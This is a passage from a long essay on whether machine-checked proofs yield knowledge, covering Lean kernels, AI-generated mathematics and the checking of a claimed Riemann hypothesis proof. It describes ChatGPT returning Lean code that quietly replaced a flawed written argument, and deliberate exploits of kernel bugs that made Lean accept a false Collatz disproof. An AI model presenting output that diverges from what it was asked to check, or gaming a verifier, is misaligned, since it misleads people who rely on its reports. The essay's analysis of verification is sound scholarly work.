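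A defender could reply that memory only preserves a conclusion the person once had reasons for, whereas a computer supplies a new conclusion, so knowing the algorithm takes the place of having done the reasoning. This reply leaves it unclear who has to know the algorithm, since few people who use Lean have read its kernel. If everyone who believes a machine-checked theorem must understand the checker, only specialists know such theorems a priori. If only some specialists need to understand it, everyone else relies on testimony, which Burge no longer regards as purely a priori. The second option is a more plausible account of who knows these theorems, but it gives up some of what Burge set out to defend.

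Burge's argument is about what one person may believe, but perhaps mathematical knowledge does not belong to individuals at all. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes the view that one reader is not reliable enough to validate a proof, so a result becomes a theorem through general agreement among mathematicians. It also notes a weakness in this view, that nobody can say how many mathematicians must check. A communal account suits a proof like Wiles's, where different people understand different parts. It suits 13 million lines of generated code less well, since there may be parts that no member of the community has read. A checker does make the individual somewhat less dependent on the community, because one person with enough computing time can recheck the whole Lean proof, while nobody can recheck all the literature behind Wiles's paper.

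### Opaque generators and independent checkers

People could inspect the program Appel and Haken ran, but nobody can follow the reasoning of a large neural network in that way. Duede and Davey imagine training a network to recognize four-colourable graphs. It has never made a mistake in testing, and it classifies all of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colourable. A mathematician would have good inductive grounds for believing this, just as Simon's colleagues had good grounds for believing Simon. Duede and Davey deny that this belief is mathematical knowledge, because nobody can say what procedure the network followed. They take the same view of a language model that outputs a theorem but can't produce a proof.

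The situation changes if the model writes out a formal derivation and a transparent program checks it. In principle, someone could then say which inference the checker was examining and which rule it was applying. Duede and Davey conclude that people can know the theorem a priori from the checker's output, even if the derivation is too long to read and nobody understands how the model found it.

One of their examples shows the division of labour on a small scale. A cap set is a collection of equal-length lists made from the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For length 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. For example, 00 and 01 could form a forbidden triple only with 02, which is not in the collection. For length 8, the largest known cap set had 496 lists until Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language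 model to find one with 512. The model wrote short programs to generate candidates, another program scored them, and the system fed earlier programs back to the model as starting points.

Checking the answer doesn't require knowing why the model wrote the program that succeeded. Any two lists have exactly one possible third, so a checker can go through all 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is always missing. Duede and Davey write that a mathematician can easily do this. It would be tedious by hand without some shortcut, but a few lines of code can do it.

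The separation works because a kernel's guarantee covers every possible input. A correct kernel accepts only valid derivations, whether the file comes from a mathematician, a language model or a random process. With a referee, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends heavily on who or what wrote the submissions. Suppose a referee accepts every correct proof and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. If 1 in 100 submissions is wrong, only about 1 in 2,000 accepted proofs will be wrong. If the submissions instead come from an AI system and 90 per cent are wrong, then out of 1,000 the same referee will accept 100 correct proofs and 45 incorrect ones, so nearly a third of the accepted proofs will be wrong.

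Kernels are programs and have sometimes had bugs, so the source of a derivation can matter a little even when a machine has checked it. A system that makes millions of attempts and learns from the kernel's responses is more likely to find a bug than a person who writes one proof, which is a reason to run several independently written checkers. The source matters more if the AI system also wrote the formal statement and its definitions, because the kernel takes these as given.

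## The view that proofs earn belief by being read and used

A kernel can accept a proof that nobody has read. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people have no good reason to believe such a proof. They were attacking program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. Its supporters hoped to give programs the certainty of mathematics, but the three replied that mathematicians get their confidence from one another rather than from formal logic.

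### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that 200,000 new theorems appeared every year. Other mathematicians ignored most of them and later contradicted some. De Millo and colleagues describe how a few gain acceptance. Someone who finds a proof tells a colleague, perhaps with a sketch on a napkin. If the idea seems interesting and plausible, the author circulates a draft and then submits a paper, which is read by referees and later by a wider audience. Readers who believe the proof put it in their own terms, which leads to new versions. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a rule about the remainders that square numbers leave, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Other people generalize the new theorem or use it in their own proofs, and engineers use it in calculations for bridges that stay up.

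One of their examples is forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in 1964 to prove a theorem in set theory. Hardly anyone understood it at first. Confidence grew as others restated it in algebraic terms and found uses for more general versions, and by 1979 graduate students in set theory were learning it routinely.

This is a good account of how confidence in an important theorem grows. A second proof is unlikely to repeat the mistakes of the first, and a false theorem that many people use will probably lead someone to a contradiction. But the process is slow. De Millo and colleagues cite Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem to show that mathematicians correct one another's errors, but that correction took eleven years. The process also works only for theorems that attract attention. De Millo and colleagues say that mathematicians choose what to read by how simple and attractive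 it looks, so most of those 200,000 theorems were barely tested.

### Why program proofs seemed different

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The proof is shallow, and nobody will describe it to a friend or search it for ideas. It may not apply if one line of the program changes. Because nobody reads, simplifies or reuses such proofs, they can't gain credibility gradually, and a person can only believe them blindly or not at all.

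Some of their objections would apply even if the proofs were interesting to read. Someone has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that this step is right. The requirements can be complicated, as with the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. When a program fails, programmers may also change the specification to reflect what they have learned about the program, so the two are no longer independent checks on each other. And people who trust a proof may leave out other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

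They also predicted that verification was "bound to fail". They thought formal proofs would be impossibly long, fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and no real program would ever get the message "VERIFIED". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor that year that they had made some excellent observations but reached the wrong conclusions. He also thought they had set up a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected far too much of it.

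### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program verification*. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. Fetzer held that a program is a causal model of an algorithm, because it makes a physical machine do something, and that no deduction can guarantee what a machine will do. Suppose someone proves that a program returns the larger of any two numbers. If a faulty memory cell stores 5 as 4, the machine will return 4 when given 5 and 3, even though the proof is correct.

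In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) notes that Fetzer largely set aside the social argument to claim that verification was impossible in principle. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wonders what Fetzer was thinking. Fetzer was arguing against verification as a *completely* reliable guarantee of performance, and he was right that a proof cannot rule out a broken chip. But a method can be well worth using without offering such a guarantee, just as engineers calculate the load on a bridge even though the calculation can't rule out bad steel.

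The objection is also weaker for mathematics than for software. The four-colour theorem is about maps, so a faulty chip cannot make it false. The fault could only make the computer wrongly report that a proof is correct, which was Tymoczko's concern.

### What happened to program verification

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, quotes the prediction that verification would fail and contrasts it with the work of Xavier Leroy, who spent years proving a compiler correct. A compiler translates programs into machine code. Leroy succeeded, and the survey reports that people became more confident in both the compiler and the software it translates. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several compilers, including Leroy's, on randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs in the others but none in the verified part of Leroy's.

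Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, cites this compiler and seL4, a verified operating-system core, as evidence that De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic. Recto still thinks they were right that success with toy programs does not simply carry over to real systems. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose their article for a book of classic papers, a colleague complained of "polemical overreach". Lewis himself pointed out that verification is now widely used for hardware designs.

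These projects refute the claim that verification could not affect anyone's confidence, but they don't show that proof alone produced the confidence. Yang's tests were independent of the proof, and using a program also tests it. De Millo and colleagues had counted successful use among the reasons to believe a theorem.

### The 722 manuscripts

DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI released mathematics written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts reported solutions or partial progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9 per cent. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.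 According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its subscription service. The company published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and promised better exposition in future releases and funding for workshops on understanding the results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that the release notes had warned of possible errors in results without a formalization.

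It is less clear how much of the collection Lean has checked. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives a figure of 162 machine-verified papers. According to Xena, around 45 per cent of the collection came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. The two figures may measure different things, since a paper can include Lean code for only part of its argument, and OpenAI planned to add more formalizations over time. By mid-November nobody had systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written code.

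### Specification, regress and utility

DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution. They argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while human attention is as limited as ever.

*Specification* concerns whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. Euler took it to hold for solids with flat faces, but a square picture frame with flat sides has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they arrived at a definition that excludes such shapes. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes in their definitions and then give flawless proofs of the wrong theorems.

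The danger is real, but Euler made his mistake without a computer. A proof assistant would have required him to define "solid" before he could prove anything about solids. If his definition had included picture frames, he could not have proved the formula. People would still have had to decide which solids the theorem should cover.

*Regress* concerns who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton say a reader must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They point to bugs that people and AI agents found in Lean during the summer of 2026, including one that let Lean accept a false disproof of a famous conjecture. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawals as a sign that the whole process is fragile.

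Part of this list is wrong, because a reader need not trust the model's reasoning once a kernel has checked the derivation. The withdrawals are weak evidence against formal checking, because no one had formalized those three papers. The kernel bugs are a better argument. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) responds that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One has a machine-checked proof that it is consistent. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent and relies on Lean's official kernel, so a reader must still take both on trust. But De Millo and colleagues (1979) praised engineers for never taking "reliable" to mean "perfect", and several kernels that can catch one another's mistakes do well by that standard.

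DeMillo and Lipton's objection about *utility* applies even if the statement is right and the kernel has no bugs. They say that an unreadable proof still conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. A graduate student can't learn a technique from it or adapt it to another problem. They even say that it fails to function as a proof at all.

They propose that AI companies submit their results to meetings of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. Someone would have to explain a theorem, defend its definitions and answer questions. An audience is unlikely to notice a sign error deep in a long calculation, the sort of mistake Lean catches, but is much better able to judge whether the result is interesting and the definitions are right.

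Ulam's estimate works out at nearly 550 theorems a day, and mathematicians coped by ignoring most of them, so the number of manuscripts has not been the main difficulty so far. A solution to a problem that people are working on is harder to ignore. DeMillo and Lipton quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" the subject because they discourage people from looking for more enlightening ones.

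### What formalizers want from formal proofs

People who formalize mathematics share some of these worries. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing in higher dimensions that another team was already formalizing. That second team tried to clean up the generated code, then found it easier to start again, still with help from AI. Buzzard intends to continue his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, although Anthropic has already produced one. Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so confirming them added little. Avigad and colleagues want definitions and lemmas that other people can build on.

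They judge the OpenAI release similarly, finding astonishing and important mathematics in it but also a remarkable disregard for readers. Most of the written explanations are impenetrable, and many differ from their formal versions, sometimes significantly. By contrast, they note, other mathematicians went on to use OpenAI's earlier work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

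Formal checking can also be part of the social process. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) describes using AI and Lean to check and improve research papers written for people to read. A referee who knows that Lean has accepted the steps can spend more time on whether the definitions are sensible and the ideas are new.

More than 300 mathematicians and others attended a meeting on these questions at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 29 October 2026. The Society's report of 16 November, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, covers proof verification, human understanding, publishing and professional recognition. In *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, DeMillo presents the report as the Society's acknowledgement that mass-produced proofs endanger the social process. But the Society describes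 the report as a summary of the range of views at the meeting, so it is evidence that mathematicians take the problem seriously but not that they agree with DeMillo about it.

### Truth and value

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends the 1979 article by arguing that its central claim was that readers make mathematics trustworthy, so an unreadable proof has no trustworthiness at all. On this reading, the article's main point was not that mechanical checking fails. That is more favorable to De Millo and colleagues than a reading centered on their prediction that no real program would ever pass a verifier. But the claim about readers is still a claim about what gives people reason to think a theorem is true, and there is now a clear case against it.

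OpenAI had earlier announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. Avigad and colleagues describe the written proof as mostly incomprehensible but see little doubt that the result is correct, because it came with a Lean formalization. Someone still had to check the formal statement, but readers had good reason to believe the result without following the argument.

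Lean's acceptance of a proof does not settle the claim about utility, which concerns the value of a result. People often want a proof for its ideas, and then someone has to be able to read it. But DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to conclude that an unreadable proof is worth almost nothing, because people can use a theorem without reading its proof. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone who relies on that test needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but does not need to read a proof of it.

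## Where a machine-checked proof can still go wrong

Lean's acceptance of the Riemann proof is a good reason to believe the hypothesis only if nothing went wrong along the way. Someone might have written the hypothesis down incorrectly in Lean, for example, or the kernel might have a bug. On 12 November 2026, eight days before the proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, shows that the checks on the Riemann proof correspond to these questions:

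1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, made the proof with the company's AI system Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge and Claude also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it, so anyone who wanted to check the proof had to work with the code.

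### Is the formal statement right?

Buzzard's post on Xena gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

This mistake would soon come to light, since a correct kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. DeDeo and Duede mention an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity in Isabelle that defined "prime" in a way no number satisfied. Any claim about all primes is true if there are no primes, so the proof showed nothing about the actual primes. The same definition could have been used to prove that every prime is even. Trying to prove that 7 is prime would have exposed the problem.

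Some statements are too long to check so easily. Buzzard's examples include the classification of finite simple groups, which a company called Axiom recently announced it had formalized. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable evidence against some mistakes. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if one definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier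 to prove, so the proof would not reveal that mistake.

The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that wherever else it is zero, the real part of s is 1/2. The statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, says the same thing and explicitly leaves out the point 1. This is a sensible precaution, because a Lean function must have a value everywhere and the library has to assign some number to ζ(1), which mathematicians leave undefined.

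*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement well before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Their project also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …, which gave the definitions a serious test. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in both Lean and number theory had also vetted the statement.

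Robin's inequality, a consequence of the proof, provides another check. It says that for every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive the inequality in Lean. If the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had been too weak, this derivation would probably have failed. Robin's inequality is also easier for a non-specialist to compare with its formal version, since it doesn't involve complex numbers.

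Alpöge's code also proves a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences like the one above. Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of functions. Someone who read only the name could think Alpöge had proved the broader claim, even though the formal statements are correct.

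A formal statement can even match the official wording of a problem but miss the question many people wanted answered, and a kernel can't determine which question is more important. OpenAI's Lean code for its work on fluids, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, includes a theorem that for some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force on the fluid, no smooth solution lasts forever. OpenAI identifies this with one of the alternatives in the official prize problem. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". In November Terence Tao was discussing a separate, incomplete proof for fluids without an outside force.

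### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

When Lean compiles a file, it turns the code that a person or an AI system wrote into complete derivations and passes them to the kernel. This can require a powerful computer. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run programs and could in theory delete files.

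Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the Riemann proof soon after its release, followed by Simon DeDeo. Within a day dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical copies of the exported proof, the file of derivations that other checkers read. Volunteers also looked for ways the code might compile without proving anything. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add new axioms, so an author could assume the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The volunteers found no use of "sorry", and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

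Code can compile and still prove less than the paper it accompanies. According to Buzzard's post, OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases (13 per cent) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so that theorem has not been machine-checked. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary itself impressive. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, and he suspects that it published the collection before some of the formalizations were finished.

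An error is harder to notice when the code states the right theorem in familiar words but defines those words differently. Suppose one file in a large collection redefined the zeta function to equal 1 everywhere. The theorem on the screen might look exactly the same, but the function would have no zeros, so it would be trivially true that all its zeros lie on the required line.

A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to Lean's manual, the user first writes the intended statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox and exports the derivations as plain data. It replays them with Lean's kernel outside the sandbox and checks that they prove the statement the user wrote. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a file that contained only the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool both confirmed that the statement of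 Alpöge's theorem was identical to the one in this file. The volunteers also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib in use matched the official one byte for byte.

Comparator's instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, list what a user has to assume, including that the sandbox works and that Lean's kernel is correct. With an extra setting, only one of two kernels has to be correct, either Lean's or an independent one called nanoda.

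The usual sign of success in Lean is the blue check marks that appear beside a theorem in the editor once the kernel has accepted it. According to Lean's manual, a person who relies on them must also trust that the people who wrote any imported libraries were honest. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with check marks beside them. The trick exploited a function for cutting pieces out of text, which misbehaved when given an extremely large position. The kernel was not at fault, and the developers have since fixed the function. The bug is a good reason to export a proof and check it in a separate process, as the volunteers did for the Riemann proof.

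### When the written proof and the code differ

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't necessarily show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. That factorization is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(0) = 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, so someone who took the result as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was correct.

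The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code follows naturally from how AI systems translate proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof contains a real mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from what was written.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper estimates the size of the derivatives of the solution to a differential equation whose input is a function F. To control the solution's derivatives up to order m, the paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

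The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it adds up the same contributions differently. The paper splits F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers. With four extra derivatives, a wave whose pair is at distance r from (0, 0) contributes at most about 1/r³. The number of pairs at roughly that distance grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute at most about 1/r², and the total over all distances is finite. The Lean proof uses a series with a fourth power instead of a third, which requires the additional derivative. The paper and the code also have different formulas for an estimate involving pressure, and they reach them by substantially different arguments.

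Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes OpenAI's theorem. They argue that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other, though they don't claim that it is wrong. This matters to anyone who wants to use one of its lemmas. For example, a mathematician who used the estimate with m + 4 derivatives would be relying on the paper alone.

Comparing a text with its formal version is slow, even when people have written both carefully. DeDeo and Duede describe a paper of about 13,000 words with 17 labelled results, whose Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Translating the code back into English doesn't remove the problem, because someone must then check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity can be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program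 will ever stop. Their result concerns the worst cases, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did themselves.

This difficulty has not arisen for the Riemann proof because there is no published text to compare with the code. If Alpöge publishes the written account he is planning, Lean's check of the code will not automatically apply to it.

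### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with the help of AI, that Lean accepted even though it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces Lean's acceptance of the disproof to a bug in how its kernel handled certain definitions.

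Lean lets people define a type of object by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, could be a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested, because trees appear inside another type, the list. To process a nested definition, the kernel creates an auxiliary type, in this case for lists of trees. Types can have parameters, such as the kind of thing a list contains. If the rules for building a type never mentioned one of its parameters, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type and never checked what the author had put there. By putting a meaningless expression in the unchecked place, someone could make the kernel accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a false one, so the same trick could have "proved" either the Collatz conjecture or its negation.

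Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report. But the original disproof had also passed nanoda, the independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to check a name inside another kind of expression that the disproof used. This bug had been fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was out of date.

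If two kernels each accepted one faulty proof in a thousand and their bugs were independent, only one faulty proof in a million would get past both. This calculation fails if the kernels share a design. A third kernel, lean4lean, had copied its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel and had the same bug. The calculation also fails if a person or an AI system deliberately looks for a faulty proof that both kernels would wrongly accept.

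Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are much help. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These cases show that a second checker can reject proofs that the first would accept. But nobody had used the bugs to publish a false theorem, so there is still no example here of a second checker correcting something mathematicians wrongly believed.

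Paulson also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In systems such as HOL Light, software outside the kernel builds definitions like the one for trees from a few basic principles. This is laborious, but a mistake in it cannot lead to a contradiction. The Collatz bug supports his criticism, because it was in a part of the kernel that HOL Light doesn't have. Paulson grants that other systems, including his own Isabelle, have had bugs too. Preferring smaller kernels also didn't much help anyone who was faced with 17 million lines of Lean in November.

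Both the Collatz bug and the ones Selsam found could be reached only by sending definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the checks that Lean normally makes first. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code for the Riemann proof also skips these checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Volunteers therefore ran several kernels. By the morning of 22 November, Lean's own checker had accepted every module of the proof, and nanoda, lean4lean and two newer kernels had accepted the exported version. Maier reported that the official kernel was still running on the complete export, although the communities' statement the day before had listed it among the kernels that had checked the export. Buzzard was also waiting for Comparator to finish. These unfinished runs mostly repeated earlier work, since the official kernel had already accepted the modules one by one. No check had rejected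 the proof.

### Checkers that come with their own proofs

The two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, are a response to the bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by their developer, recalls that people had long relied on having several checkers, but that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in them. The Lean Kernel Arena website now tests 36 checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid ones they accept. A checker that passes all these tests may still have bugs.

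At the end of July, Breitner began work on a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, giving a separate guarantee for every proof it accepted. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. With con-leche, Breitner instead aimed for a single proof that covers everything the checker will ever accept.

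de Moura describes what that proof establishes: everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model assigns a set to every Lean statement and treats each proof of the statement as a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. The argument covers flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes in the checker.

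Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. An AI system from the same company also helped write the Riemann proof, but this is not a serious problem because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

The guarantee depends on set theory being consistent, on the official kernel having checked that proof correctly, on the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, and on the software and hardware that program runs on. Breitner made con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, to reduce the risk from the compiler. It comes with a proof that it follows the same checking method as con-leche. The translation reduces the risk because Lean's compiler and Rust's compiler are very unlikely to have the same bug.

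Lean's kernel checks the proof about con-leche, and con-leche then checks proofs for Lean, which may seem circular. The arrangement would be worthless if con-leche's proof were the only evidence, but other kernels check the Riemann proof too. For the result to be wrong, the official kernel would have to have accepted a bad proof about con-leche, con-leche would have to contain an actual bug, and the Riemann code would have to exploit that bug along with bugs in all the other kernels. The Collatz disproof exploited two bugs at once, but it was a deliberate attempt, and one of the bugs had already been fixed.

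The assumption that set theory is consistent is different, because more checking can't remove it. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so any proof of its consistency has to assume something the system can't prove. Most ordinary mathematics relies on set theory too, so a contradiction there would undermine a refereed proof just as badly.

The regress of checkers ends without certainty, because we still have to rely on set theory and on the belief that many different computers did not all make compatible mistakes. Flyspeck's audit had already taken much the same approach, which involved replaying a proof in a second system and then reading the final theorem, a step that no additional kernel can replace.

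### How this compares with refereed mathematics

The error rate of machine-checked proofs is hard to compare with that of refereed papers, because an error in a paper is recorded only if someone finds it. A paper with no recorded errors may be correct, or it may just have had no careful readers. DeDeo and Duede write that even proofs in leading journals and textbooks have gaps and, fairly often, local mistakes. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how a proof seems complete to its author until a tiny error appears, and fixing it leads to another.

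The best-documented errors come from proofs that people had unusual reasons to recheck. The flaws in Kempe's and Tait's proofs of the four-colour theorem were fatal, but the Flyspeck team filled the gap in the Kepler proof. Referees can therefore miss both fatal and fixable errors, but we can't infer from these cases how common either kind is, because difficult and famous proofs are not typical.

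In the OpenAI release, the three withdrawn papers were less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 that had no Lean code, but this is not the figure we need. No referee had read these papers, and errors that surface within a day are presumably only some of the errors that exist.

A human-written proof released on the same day as Alpöge's shows how hard it is to find errors by reading. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and also claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. The draft had not been through a journal, so this isn't a failure of refereeing. Alpöge's proof is far longer, but its steps could be checked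 without waiting for a volunteer to read them.

There is no reliable error rate for formal proofs either. The known failures are mostly wrong definitions, incomplete formalizations and deliberate attacks on a kernel. Breitner had never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's experience over a fairly short period, and an exploit that passed every checker might go unnoticed.

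Even without failure rates, refereeing and machine checking clearly fail in different ways. An author can often repair a bad step that referees missed, but a machine-checked proof that passes only because of a bug may contain no real argument to repair. The Collatz disproof, for example, contained no useful idea about Collatz sequences. The wording of the statement also matters more in formal checking, because a referee who understands the subject may correct a slip in a definition without noticing, while a kernel applies the definition as written.

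*Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) presents case studies in which including machine-checked proofs with an ordinary paper was practical. The Riemann proof has no such paper, so the case for believing it depends on the formal checks. Experts examined the theorem's short statement before the proof existed, and several kernels with different origins have accepted every step. Mathematicians routinely say they know a theorem they haven't read the paper for, because two or three referees approved it. By that standard, anyone who has followed these checks knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

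## Whether a proof nobody can read can explain its theorem

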